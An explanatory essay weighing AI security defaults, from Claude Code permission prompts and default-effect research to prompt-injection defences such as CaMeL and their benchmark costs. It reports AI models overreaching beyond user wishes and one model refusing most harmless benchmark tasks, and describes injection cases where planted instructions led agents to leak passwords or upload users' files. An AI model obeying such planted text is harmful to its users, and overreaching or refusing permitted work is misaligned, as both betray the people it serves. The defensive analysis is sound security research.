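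More experienced users also loosen protections more often. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study reposted by the Greek Courier, covers all interactive use of Claude Code by people who signed up after September 19, 2025. The rate of automatic approval, which means letting Claude run without any manual approval, was about 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions. It was over 40% among those with 750 or more, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki. Automatic approval in this sense is different from the later auto mode.

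Anthropic interprets the rise in automatic approval as a gradual build-up of trust, but adds that some users may just have been adjusting the product to suit a preference for independence. Another possible explanation is that the heaviest users liked automatic approval from the beginning. The study appeared in February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day since September, which is unusual. Anthropic would have to follow the same users over time to tell whether their habits changed or the heaviest users were different from the start.

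Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, which suggests they were not simply paying less attention. The rate rose from 5% among people with about ten sessions to around 9%. They had probably stopped approving each step and were watching the work as a whole, stepping in when something looked wrong. This may well be a better use of a skilled developer's time, but it is a riskier defence against prompt injection, because a single command can send a password to an attacker's server and the developer may notice only afterwards.

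### Why constant questions protect so little

Developers who kept the manual default may not have gotten much protection from it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and the company later put the figure at 97%. These rates alone don't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe and an attentive developer would have approved those.

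The evidence of carelessness comes from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, who refused a clearly dangerous command less and less often as a session went on. This is habituation, the weakening of a response to something repeated without consequences. Suppose a developer sees a hundred prompts a day and one in five thousand is dangerous. The dangerous one arrives, on average, after about fifty working days. By then the developer has clicked "approve" thousands of times, and each time the work continued without harm. Refusing would have meant stopping to read a command and perhaps finding another way to do the task. The dangerous prompt appears in the same box as the others, with the same buttons, so little about it breaks the habit.

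Developers reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Rejecting a plan is usually a decision about the work rather than about security, so the two rates measure somewhat different things. But the contrast suggests that people still read a question when it comes up less often and the answer matters to them.

Together, loosening and habituation weaken what was, on paper, one of the strictest defaults in any AI product. If a quarter of sessions skip the prompts entirely, and users in the remaining sessions refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers did, the default stops only about 10% of dangerous commands overall (0.75 × 0.136). This rough estimate assumes that dangerous commands are equally common in both kinds of session and that developers are no more careful than the testers. Even if developers refused three times as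 many, the default would miss about 70% of dangerous commands.

Two-factor sign-in is much less exposed to this problem. Microsoft's security defaults ask most users for a second factor mainly when they use a new device or app, so requests are fairly rare. A thief who has only the password can't pass the check by clicking "approve" on the login page. Much of the protection therefore remains even if the account's owner is tired and inattentive.

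Auto mode deals with habituation by asking people for approval far less often. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, its classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. When an action is blocked, Claude usually tries another approach without involving the user.

The default also gives some developers who had loosened their settings more protection than they had chosen, because auto mode ignores very broad approval rules, such as one that approves anything run by Python. Anthropic did not override the choice of people who had deliberately picked a different starting mode, although it may ask them once whether they want to switch.

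Anthropic acknowledged that relying on the classifier is "arguably a regression" for a developer who reviews each action carefully. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, the classifier missed 17%. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

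## Why do defaults have such an effect, and when does it fade?

For years, Microsoft urged businesses to adopt two-factor sign-in, with little success. It then turned the feature on for them, and most left it on. But many Claude Code users loosened the strict default they started with. The default effect is the rise in the share of people who end up with an option when it becomes the default. Researchers have measured it since the 1990s, mostly in areas like pensions, insurance and organ donation, and their findings help explain why the effect can be strong in one case and weak in another.

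### Three causes

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) considers three possible causes of default effects: effort, implied advice, and people's tendency to judge losses relative to their starting point.

Changing a default takes effort because users have to find the setting, understand it and make a decision. Even people who fully intend to do this often put it off. If effort were the only cause, the effect would fade as people got round to changing the setting. A protection that is on by default would last longest when its switch is buried in a menu and nothing reminds users of it. People would turn off protections that interrupt them soonest, because each interruption is another occasion to do so.

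People may also read the default as advice. Someone who has never heard of prompt injection can reasonably assume that OpenAI has turned on whatever an ordinary user needs. But a dissident might also conclude that a hardened mode is unnecessary because it is off by default. This reason for keeping defaults depends on trust. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite evidence that defaults work less well when people distrust whoever designed the choice, so users who suspect a company of restricting features to protect itself are probably quicker to loosen those restrictions.

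The third cause is that people usually mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, and the default determines whether they see a change as a loss or a gain. Someone who has used ChatGPT's agent mode for a year sees its removal by Lockdown Mode as a loss, while a new user who starts without agent mode sees turning it on as a gain. New users should therefore be more likely than existing users to keep a restrictive default. People probably mind losing the protection less than losing a feature, since they notice when a feature is missing but not when an attack fails.

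### Automatic pensions

The best evidence comes from the 401(k), an American workplace pension account. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000) studied a large health and insurance company that began enrolling new employees automatically in April 1998. The company put 3% of their pay into a money market fund, a safe investment with low returns, unless they chose otherwise. Employees hired in the year before the change had to sign up themselves.

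After 3 to 15 months at the company, 86% of the automatically enrolled employees were in the plan, compared with 37% of the earlier group at the same stage. The company had also dropped a one-year waiting period, but Madrian and Shea found separately that this made almost no difference. Automatic enrollment raised participation most in the groups where it had been lowest. The gap between white and Black employees, for example, shrank from 21 percentage points to 7.

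About 61% of the new employees also kept the default contribution rate and fund, saving 3% of their pay in that fund, a combination that only 1% of the longer-serving employees had. Among participants, the share who kept both the default rate and the default fund fell from 92% to 57% over the first 15 months, as one would expect if many people had been putting off the decision. Participation stayed at around 85%, because nearly everyone who wanted to leave the plan did so in the first month.

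Madrian and Shea also found a sign that people took the default as advice. Some longer-serving employees, whom the company never enrolled automatically, joined the plan after the change. They had to pick a fund themselves, so choosing the default saved them no effort. Yet they were much more likely to pick the money market fund than colleagues who had joined the plan before that fund became the default for new employees.

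Madrian and Shea also estimated that about 12% of the new employees would have joined anyway and chosen a different savings rate, but settled for the default of 3%. Most of them probably saved less as a result, since about three-quarters of savers had picked 6% or more before the change. In security, a moderate set of default protections might similarly reassure a few at-risk users who would otherwise have looked for a hardened mode.

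### What remained after several years

Enrolling people in a pension plan by default can raise their savings by much less than early results suggest. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in the savings rate, or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. A simple projection from early results, like those suggested by pioneering studies, put the average gain in saving at 2.6% of income. When they tracked what happened to the money, they found a gain of 0.6%.

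Some of the gain disappeared because employees who had not been automatically enrolled caught up on their own. Many people also changed jobs before they had the right to keep all of their employer's contributions, and those who left withdrew 42% of the money in their accounts. Employees also rejected the automatic increases far more often than earlier research implied. In a larger group of 21 plans, only 43% accepted the increase on the first date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third. The pension company Vanguard found higher acceptance among its own customers, about 60% even after three years. Choi and colleagues suggest that the increases may have been more noticeable to employees in their sample.

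Nine firms are a small sample, and some of the things that weakened the savings defaults have no counterpart in security. If a user would have turned on two-factor sign-in next year anyway, the default has still protected the account for a year. Job changes do have a counterpart, because a person who moves to a new employer's pension plan starts again at its lowest savings rate, just as an iPhone user who adds a Mac has to turn on Lockdown Mode there separately. The rejected increases are an even closer parallel to a hardened mode, because employees could see each one in their pay.

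### Organ donation

The most famous chart of default effects comes from Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein's 2003 comparison of European countries. As Jachimowicz and colleagues recount, the share of people registered as organ donors was in the high nineties where consent was opt-out and far lower where it was opt-in. In the Netherlands, an opt-in country, the share was about 28%, and a mailing of more than 12 million letters had failed to raise it.

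In an opt-out country, the chart's figures count everyone who hasn't refused to donate, including people who have never thought about it. People often misread them. In *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?*, Collins complains that even well-known behavioural scientists have done so, and quotes Dan Ariely describing the figures as the percentage of people willing to donate. Companies' uptake figures need the same care, because a default can put a protection on millions of accounts whose owners don't know it exists.

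Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment with 161 people, which is more informative about what people want. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed to be organ donors, compared with 82% when they had to opt out and 79% when there was no default and they had to choose. Changing the answer took one click, so effort can't explain much of the difference. The opt-in rule seems to have kept many willing people from agreeing to donate.

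The effect on actual donations was much smaller than the effect on registration. After allowing for differences in religion, education and transplant facilities, the two researchers estimated that presumed consent raised donations from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, or about 16%. Economists who followed 22 countries over ten years also found higher donation rates under presumed consent, and noted that most countries let the family make the final decision regardless of the law. Comparisons between countries are hard to interpret because governments that presume consent may also support transplants in other ways that aren't measured. The review *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) treats presumed consent as one influence among many and stresses investment in the hospitals and staff needed for transplants.

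### The average default, and how much it varies

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people, that compared opt-in and opt-out versions of the same choice. On average, the opt-out default raised the outcome by 0.68 standard deviations, a unit that lets studies with different measures be combined. For yes-or-no choices, the increase was about 27 percentage points. The default had a clear positive effect in 46 cases, no clear effect in ten, and a clear negative effect in two. Chance differences in who took part explained almost none of this variation.

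To find out why, two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger each of the three causes. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like advice or like the existing state of affairs. Effort made no measurable difference, but Jachimowicz and colleagues warn against concluding that it doesn't matter, because few of the studies varied how hard it was to opt out. Chile at one point made refusing organ donation harder by replacing a tick-box with a notarised statement, and that probably had some effect.

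Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices than on other choices, and smaller effects on environmental ones. Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that people hold stronger views about the environment than about products. If so, security defaults should work very well on people who have no opinion about a feature and poorly on those who use it every day.

The effect also seems to depend on how long people think. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White and colleagues (2021) report four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, and combine them with four pilot studies. The default had a larger influence when people decided quickly, and little or none when they took longer. The pension results can fit this pattern, since employees had months to reconsider but most probably never spent an hour doing so.

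Experiments on security settings are harder to find. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) mentions consent to marketing emails among the areas where earlier researchers had found that people tended to keep the default. That is a privacy choice of a sort, but users give up almost nothing by refusing. Microsoft's and Google's sign-in programmes involved a real protection, but neither was a randomised experiment.

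### The dispute over nudges

A default is a kind of nudge, a way of presenting a choice that steers people without removing any option. Other nudges include reminders, clearer labels and telling people what their neighbours do. An argument began in 2022 over whether nudges work at all, but its conclusions may not apply to defaults.

Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects of nudges of every kind and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations, as the research-methods blog Data Colada describes. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Researchers and journals are more likely to publish a success than a failure, so the published average is too high. When Maier and colleagues adjusted for this by estimating how many results were missing and what they would have shown, the average fell to 0.04.

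Maier and colleagues found fairly strong evidence against an average effect for nudges that provide information or help people follow through on a plan. The evidence was inconclusive for nudges that change the structure of a choice, a group that includes defaults and other techniques. The estimated effect for this group was 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.23, and the data were about three times as likely if such nudges had an average effect as if they had none.

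Data Colada objected to averaging such different studies. In their *Rejoinder* on their own blog, Bayesian Spectacles, Maier and colleagues accepted that the variety of the studies was an important issue. That variety produces oddities, such as the largest effect in the data, 3.08, which Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) traces to a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. Many customers cleared their plates and so ate identical amounts, which made the standard deviation very small and the standardised effect very large. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80.

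Replication Index argues that many nudges can work even if the average effect is near zero. The correction methods assume that true effects are spread evenly around the average. Because 91% of published effects are positive, the methods imply that many negative effects went unpublished. But those negative effects may never have existed, and most nudges may do very little while a few do a lot. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

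That is a fair criticism, but the article then reports the average of only the positive effects, which it puts at between 0.26 and 0.44 using the critics' own models. This average is less reassuring than it sounds, because a company about to try a nudge doesn't know whether the effect will be positive. If true effects averaged zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, as one of the models implies, the positive half would still average about 0.4.

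Other work suggests that nudges in general have modest effects. DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared published academic trials with 126 trials by two large American "nudge units", teams that test such ideas for governments. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by 8.7 percentage points in the academic papers, but only 1.4 points in the units' trials, which covered 23 million people. The units mostly tested letters, emails and other messages. In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) corrected for publication bias and reached a conclusion like Maier's for climate behaviour.

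These results are a good reason to doubt that a cleverly worded email will persuade many journalists to turn on a hardened mode, but a much weaker reason to doubt that defaults work. Madrian and Shea saw participation more than double across a whole company's new employees, and a few unpublished failed studies would not overturn that result. The average of 0.68 for defaults could still be too high. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for publication bias and found, if anything, that large effects were missing, but they cautioned that such tests are unreliable when studies differ this much.

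### When everyone should have to choose

A company can also ask people to choose instead of setting a default. Carroll and colleagues studied a large financial firm that did this by accident. Until November 1997, new employees had 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join the pension plan. The form came in a packet with others that the law required, and only about 5% failed to return it. The firm then switched to a telephone system for its own convenience, and employees were left out of the plan unless they called to join.

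Three months after starting work, 69% of employees who had to choose whether to join the savings plan were in it, compared with 41% of those hired the following year, who didn't have to choose. The gap shrank to 17 percentage points after two years and to 5 after three and a half, as the second group caught up. The deadline doesn't seem to have made people careless, since they picked savings rates similar to those the second group reached after about 30 months. The switch from paper to telephone may have contributed to the gap, but Carroll and colleagues could not separate its effect.

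They also built a mathematical model of which arrangement is best. Each person has an ideal setting, and the default may be some distance from it. Every period, the person either puts up with a loss L, which grows with the square of that distance, or changes the setting at a cost c in time and trouble. The cost varies from period to period, so it can be sensible to wait for a quiet week. The person acts when c is below some cutoff c*. The total loss they can expect, φ, is then:

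φ = E(c | c < c*) · P(c < c*) + (L + φ) · P(c > c*)

The first part is the average trouble of making the change, multiplied by the chance that this is a good week to do it. The second is the loss from waiting, after which the person faces the same decision again. The number β, which represents procrastination, is the weight people give to future trouble and losses compared with present ones. Someone with a β of 1 weighs them equally, while someone with a β of 0.5 gives future ones half the weight.

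Suppose it takes between 5 and 35 minutes to work out the right setting and change it, depending on the week, and the wrong setting wastes 6 minutes a week. A person with a β of 1 will act in any week when the job takes less than about 24 minutes, and will lose about 18 minutes in total. A person with a β of 0.5 will wait for a week when it takes less than about 14 minutes, which usually means a longer wait and a total loss of about 23 minutes. If they had to decide immediately, each would lose 20 minutes on average, so active choice helps the procrastinator and slightly hurts the other person.

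In this model, a default in the middle is best if people have similar needs and procrastinate only a little, because few of them have to change it. If their needs differ widely and they procrastinate a lot, active choice is better, because any single default leaves many people with the wrong setting. When procrastination is severe, active choice is better even if needs differ only slightly.

When people's needs vary but they don't procrastinate much, the planner can also put the default near one end of the range on purpose. It suits the people at that end, while those at the other end find it so unsuitable that they change it at once. A large number of opt-outs therefore doesn't prove that a default is bad. For instance, Codex starts without network access, and a developer who needs it will find out almost immediately and make a deliberate decision.

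Carroll and colleagues limit their conclusions to choices that people understand better than the planner does. They think this applies to how much to save, which depends on a person's family and plans, but not to which funds to buy. They prefer a well-chosen default when most people lack the relevant knowledge and need roughly the same thing.

### A default that takes features away

This theory seems to support the way OpenAI and Apple offer their hardened modes. Having the modes off by default suits most users, and the few who face serious attackers should turn them on quickly because the default is so far from their ideal setting. In the pension data, people who wanted to save the most did enrol soonest.

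But this only works if people feel the loss. A journalist who leaves Lockdown Mode off loses nothing from week to week, perhaps for years, and then an attacker may get everything in the mailbox. In the model's terms, the true L is large but the L that the journalist notices is close to zero, so changing the setting never seems worth the trouble. Many of the people who need an opt-in mode therefore won't feel the pressure to turn it on.

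Turning the mode on for everyone would create the opposite problem. A user who asks ChatGPT to book a table and learns that agent mode is unavailable notices the loss immediately, so the default effect could disappear in days. The closest evidence is the falling acceptance of automatic increases in pension contributions and the many Claude Code users who got rid of permission prompts. Neither matches closely, since a contribution increase reduces someone's pay and a prompt interrupts work without removing a feature. But both suggest that people reconsider a default when they keep noticing its drawbacks.

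If a hardened mode were on by default, the users who left it on would mostly be those who rarely want the features it blocks. They would get extra protection while giving up almost nothing, though someone who has never connected a mailbox to ChatGPT also has less for an attacker to steal. Users who turned the whole mode off to get one feature back might be less protected than they would be under a milder default.

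Active choice looks attractive here because users' needs differ and many procrastinate, but users may not understand the choice well enough. A user knows better than OpenAI how much they would miss live browsing, but OpenAI knows far more about how data gets stolen. Carroll and colleagues faced the same problem with pensions and suggested making employees choose how much to save while giving them a default fund. The equivalent in an AI product would be to make users choose how much convenience to give up and let the company decide which features to restrict at each level. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode already bundles its restrictions this way but doesn't require users to choose.

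The timing of the question would matter, because most people hurry through set-up screens, and White's experiments suggest that hurried people rely on whatever cue they are given. If one button were labelled "recommended", most of them would probably press it, and the active choice would again act as a default.

Companies that keep their hardened modes optional can still make them easier to adopt. Reminders alone may do little. Carroll and colleagues looked at a survey about retirement saving that went to 1,503 employees who weren't in their firm's pension plan. Over the next four months, 3.3% of those who answered it enrolled, compared with 3.7% of those who didn't. Only 123 people answered, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. Simplifying the decision worked better. Some employees received a postcard with a savings rate and an investment already filled in, and others could use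 a website to choose a rate and accept a ready-made investment. Participation rose by 10 to 25 percentage points, even though the default stayed the same.

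## What do users give up for stronger protection?

People reconsider a protection when they keep noticing its drawbacks, so it matters how large the drawbacks are and who bears them. A protection can remove features, make some tasks fail, or take up time and attention. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode mostly removes features, such as agent mode and live browsing. A filter that scans web pages for attacks keeps every feature but sometimes removes text the assistant needs. Permission prompts remove neither features nor text, but someone has to spend time and attention answering them.

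People who never used a feature lose nothing when it is disabled. Suppose two people turn on Lockdown Mode and lose agent mode. One uses ChatGPT to polish emails and won't notice. The other runs a small import business and has the agent fill in customs forms every morning, so she loses most of the product's value. The average loss across all users would not describe either person's experience well.

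Both of them can work out this loss in advance, but failed tasks are harder to predict. The assistant may stop after several minutes without finishing, or return a summary that lacks an important paragraph, and the user can't easily tell whether the protection or the model caused the problem. Mader had the same trouble with the transit ticket.

### Counting failed tasks

Researchers measure failed tasks with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Much of this research uses the benchmark from *AgentDojo* (2024), which gives an agent simulated office, chat, banking and travel accounts, 70 tools, and 97 ordinary tasks, such as counting the day's appointments. Researchers plant instructions in the material the agent will read, for example to send a security code to an attacker. Software then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent finished the user's task and whether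 the attack succeeded. Researchers need both scores because an agent that did nothing would resist every attack without completing any tasks.

*ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) compared several defences on AgentDojo, with 629 attacked runs, and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with 60 tasks and 560 attacked runs. These are its results for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that is fairly easy to attack. "Tasks" means ordinary tasks completed without an attack, and "attacks" means attacks that succeeded.

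| Defence | AgentDojo tasks | AgentDojo attacks | AgentDyn tasks | AgentDyn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 46.7% | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Repeating the user's request | 88.8% | 35.8% | 63.3% | 31.2% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 49.3% | 1.2% | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| PromptArmor (filter) | 71.0% | 8.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| CaMeL (separates commands from data) | 33.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AuthGraph (rules outside the model) | 76.0% | 1.0% | 51.0% | 2.0% |
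| ATrust (keeps only relevant text) | 79.1% | 1.2% | 63.3% | 4.4% |

Reminding the agent of the user's request improved its ordinary work, but about a third of the attacks still got through. The filters stopped far more attacks but did badly on AgentDyn, where web pages and messages often contain legitimate instructions that the agent has to follow. A shop might tell the agent to enter a verification code, and a filter that treats every instruction as a possible attack will remove that one too.

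On AgentDojo, the agent completed 71% of ordinary tasks with or without the PromptArmor filter. But when an attack was present, the agent finished only 21% of its tasks with the filter, compared with 61% without it. Zhang and Lu point out that some filters discard an entire text, including whatever the user needed, when they find something malicious in it. An attacker who can't steal anything may therefore still be able to stop the assistant from working.

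A better filter can block attacks while losing fewer ordinary tasks. In a small test in *CT0* (2026), an agent without a guard completed 23 of 32 ordinary tasks, and 16 of 64 attacks succeeded. One guard model cut successful attacks to 4 but also cut completed tasks to 13. With a second guard, only 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks. The test used just two kinds of attack, so the exact numbers matter less than the gap between the two guards.

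Rules that ordinary software enforces can also add protection with little loss of usefulness. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) cites results for Progent, a system that restricts which tools an agent may use. With GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark, successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, while completed tasks fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%.

ATrust, which Zhang and Lu designed, had the best overall balance in their own tests. A small model splits each incoming text into pieces and passes on only those relevant to the task. The defence relies on that model's judgement, which attackers can try to manipulate. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, adding one sentence that declared all the sources "trusted and useful" raised successful attacks from 3.6% to 12.1%.

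### Separating commands from data

CaMeL, which researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, has the strongest guarantees in the table and the largest losses. Its planning model receives the user's request, never reads outside text, and writes a short program that lists the steps to take. A second, quarantined model reads the outside text but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can block a step that would send private data to the wrong person.

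In the holiday-flats example, the program would fetch the page, have the quarantined model summarise it, and show the user the result. The hidden lines could still make the summary false, but they couldn't get the assistant to open the mailbox, because the program has no step for that and nothing on the page can add one.

The drawback is that the planner has to decide on the steps before the page is read. If the page says that the prices are in a separate document, an ordinary agent opens the document, while CaMeL can do so only if the planner allowed for that. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that most of the failed tasks they examined had this cause. It also explains CaMeL's score of zero on AgentDyn, where agents often need to follow instructions they find along the way, the behavior CaMeL is designed to prevent.

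Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and ran the 97 tasks with and without CaMeL. They also paired every task with every attack in the same environment, which gave 949 attacked runs for each model. These are the results for four of their five models:

| Model | Tasks without CaMeL | Tasks with CaMeL | Attacks without CaMeL | Attacks with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
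| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

GPT-4.1 completes about 78 of 100 ordinary tasks without CaMeL and about 38 with it. CaMeL also reduces successful attacks from about 36 in 100 to fewer than one.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If one task in 1,000 contains an attack, the user loses about 1,100 tasks for every theft that CaMeL prevents. At five minutes a task, that is more than 90 hours of work, which is too much for someone whose assistant mainly books restaurants. For a dissident who faces an attack in one task out of 20, the loss is about 23 tasks, or less than two hours, and the theft would probably do the dissident more harm.

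With GPT-5.5, the user would lose 13 tasks out of 100 and gain no protection, because none of the attacks worked even without CaMeL. Better models seem to reduce the number of tasks lost and make CaMeL less necessary. But the loss doesn't shrink steadily as models improve. On another set of 112 industrial-maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5 lost only 5 percentage points under CaMeL, while Fable 5, also one of the strongest models in the study, lost 21.

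Stopping the few attacks that still succeeded under CaMeL also reduced the number of tasks completed. These attacks passed from one agent to another. The first agent copied text from a web page into its request to a second agent, which treated the request as coming from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevented this by making agents send instructions and outside data separately. No attacks succeeded after that. For GPT-4.1, this lowered the attack success rate from 0.5% to zero, but the share of tasks completed fell again, from 38.1% to 24.7%.

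How much CaMeL reduces task completion also depends on how carefully someone sets it up. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* reports a much better result for the original system than the figures above, with 77% of AgentDojo tasks completed, compared with 84% without protection. A different model may explain part of the gap, and tool documentation may explain some of it too. The planner needs an exact description of each tool's output format because it has to write code that handles the output before seeing any of it. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to get reasonable results.

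Developers also pay for the extra computing. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The adapted design uses 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes, which usually determine the price), or 6.57 times as many with an additional check on what the screen shows. Even with that check, fake cookie banners and subtly altered images could mislead the agent. An attacker can't add steps to the plan, but can sometimes influence which of the planned steps the agent takes.

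### What the benchmarks miss

A low attack rate on a benchmark may only mean that the attacks were weak or old. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because participants in a large public competition succeeded against every leading model they attacked. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time in one test, but the rate rose to 5–6% when an attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt them. A protection that looks pointless against a fixed list of attacks may therefore still be useful to someone facing an attacker who keeps trying.

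Some failures come from the test itself. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the test environment with attacks. Of the other 45, it completed 91% without CaMeL and 84% with it, a loss of about three tasks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an AgentDojo task that no agent could complete, however good its defences, because the agent has to pay a bill and the planted text has replaced the bill's contents.

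Benchmarks also count all failures equally. An agent that declines to pay a bill scores the same as one that pays the wrong amount, although most people would much prefer the first. Studies often leave out time and money too. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) examined 92 papers on defences and found that only 18 measured security, usefulness, token use and delay together. One of the 18 covers IPIGuard, which kept successful attacks below 1% and completed 67.7% of ordinary tasks, with a delay of about 14 seconds. That delay is tolerable for a report that takes ten minutes to write but annoying when someone only wants the time of their next meeting.

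### How much slower is a hardened browser?

Browser makers faced a similar trade-off earlier. The hardened modes from Apple and Google both turn off just-in-time compilation, which speeds up JavaScript. Microsoft began testing the same restriction in its Edge browser in 2021 as "Super Duper Secure Mode". The purpose was to remove a common source of security flaws. Malwarebytes' *Edge's Super Duper Secure Mode benchmarked* (2021) reports that just under half of the recorded flaws in the JavaScript engine that Edge shares with Chrome were related to this compiler, and that more than half of the Chrome exploits used in real attacks relied on such flaws.

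How much speed users lose depends heavily on the test. Edge scored 58% worse on Speedometer 2.0, a standard browser test, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft Edge browser is getting a "Super-Duper Secure Mode" experiment*. In a different test by Malwarebytes, JavaScript took 523 milliseconds without the compiler and 278 with it. Searching text for patterns was more than six times slower, while 3D calculations took only about 30% longer.

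These tests run JavaScript almost continuously, which few web pages do. HotHardware's *How Microsoft Edge Super Duper Secure Mode Will Prioritize Your Security* reports that when Microsoft imitated real websites and measured memory, page loading, start-up and power, most results did not change. Microsoft also said that users "rarely notice a difference in their daily browsing", though it called this evidence anecdotal. People who volunteer to test an experimental security feature may also be unusually patient. Still, the claim fits Mader's experience with the iPhone's hardened mode, which made little difference on most days.

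Stronger protection can slow a browser enough that some people would notice immediately. Barré warns in *Improving WASM Performance in Microsoft Edge by Disabling Enhanced Security* that programs in WebAssembly, a format for demanding software that runs in the browser, can be five to ten times slower in Edge's enhanced security mode. Someone who reads the news all day gives up almost nothing, but someone who edits video in a browser may find the mode unusable. Malwarebytes predicted that people who complained online about a slow browser would soon be told to re-enable the compiler that the mode disables.

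The protection also turned out to be less complete than the early figures suggested. Sharma, Balaji and colleagues (2026) note in *Mohabi* that turning off the compiler would not have prevented 5 of the 12 exploits against Chrome's JavaScript engine in 2025. Removing a risky component also helps less if its replacement has had less scrutiny. Edge's hardened mode needs another way to run WebAssembly, and Wang and Chen describe in *Enhanced Insecurity Mode* 23 flaws in that replacement, each of which could let an attacker run code.

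Sharma and colleagues kept the compiler and built a version of Firefox that confines the whole JavaScript engine to a sandbox, so an attacker who takes over the engine can't use it to corrupt the rest of the browser. Their version was about 24% slower on two standard tests. Turning off the compiler slows JavaScript much more, because the compiler makes it 3.5 to 7 times faster in Firefox. The sandboxed version would therefore be far easier to give to everyone, though it is still a research prototype, and 24% may be too much for a browser that competes on speed.

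### Fewer interruptions

Sandboxes can also reduce the attention that a protection requires from users. When commands run inside its sandbox, Claude Code has little reason to ask the user about each one, and Anthropic found that permission prompts fell by 84%. A developer who would have seen 50 prompts sees 8, and is more likely to read them.

The sandbox also helps when a user's attention would not. In a security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste friendly-looking instructions into Claude Code, including a step that sent the employee's cloud passwords to an outside address. Claude followed that step in 24 of 25 attempts because the request appeared to come from its user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would reliably have stopped it.

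A sandbox still has to let some things through. Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work, could always contact Anthropic's own servers because it can't function without them. An outside researcher hid instructions in a file, along with a key to a different Anthropic account, and Claude uploaded the user's files to that account. The sandbox allowed the upload, as designed, because the address was on its approved list. Anthropic now blocks requests that use anyone else's key, which closes this route without taking anything from the user. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, the built-in file tools and connections to outside services still run directly on the user's computer.

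Some of the burden also falls on other people. Cowork's first version ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files, and the product became unusable whenever that machine failed to start. Anthropic fixed this by moving part of the agent outside. Companies' security teams also complained that their monitoring software couldn't track what the agent was doing inside the virtual machine. They can collect its logs afterwards, but the logs don't let them watch the agent live.

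With the classifier behind auto mode, Anthropic accepted more missed dangers in exchange for far fewer interruptions. The classifier has a quick first stage that blocks anything doubtful and a slower second stage that reconsiders those blocks. In Anthropic's early tests, the first stage alone would have stopped 85 of every 1,000 harmless actions. Adding the second stage reduced this to 4, but the share of real overreaching actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. This trade-off is probably right for most developers, who would otherwise turn the checks off, but a bank might reasonably prefer the stricter version.

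### Losing the account for good

If someone with an ordinary ChatGPT account loses their second sign-in method, OpenAI's support staff can verify their identity and give them a one-time login by email. Users of Advanced Account Security can't get this help, so a few of them may be locked out permanently.

Whether it is wise to enrol in a hardened mode depends partly on how likely the user is to be attacked. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one enrolled user in 1,000 loses every passkey and recovery key in a given year. If thieves would otherwise take over one in 10,000 typical accounts that year, a typical user who enrols is ten times more likely to be locked out than to be saved from a takeover. If thieves would otherwise take over one in 50 prominent dissidents' accounts, a dissident who enrols is 20 times more likely to be saved from a takeover than to be locked out. A takeover may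 also be much worse than a lockout for the dissident's contacts, because it exposes the account's contents to someone else, while a lockout destroys only the owner's access.

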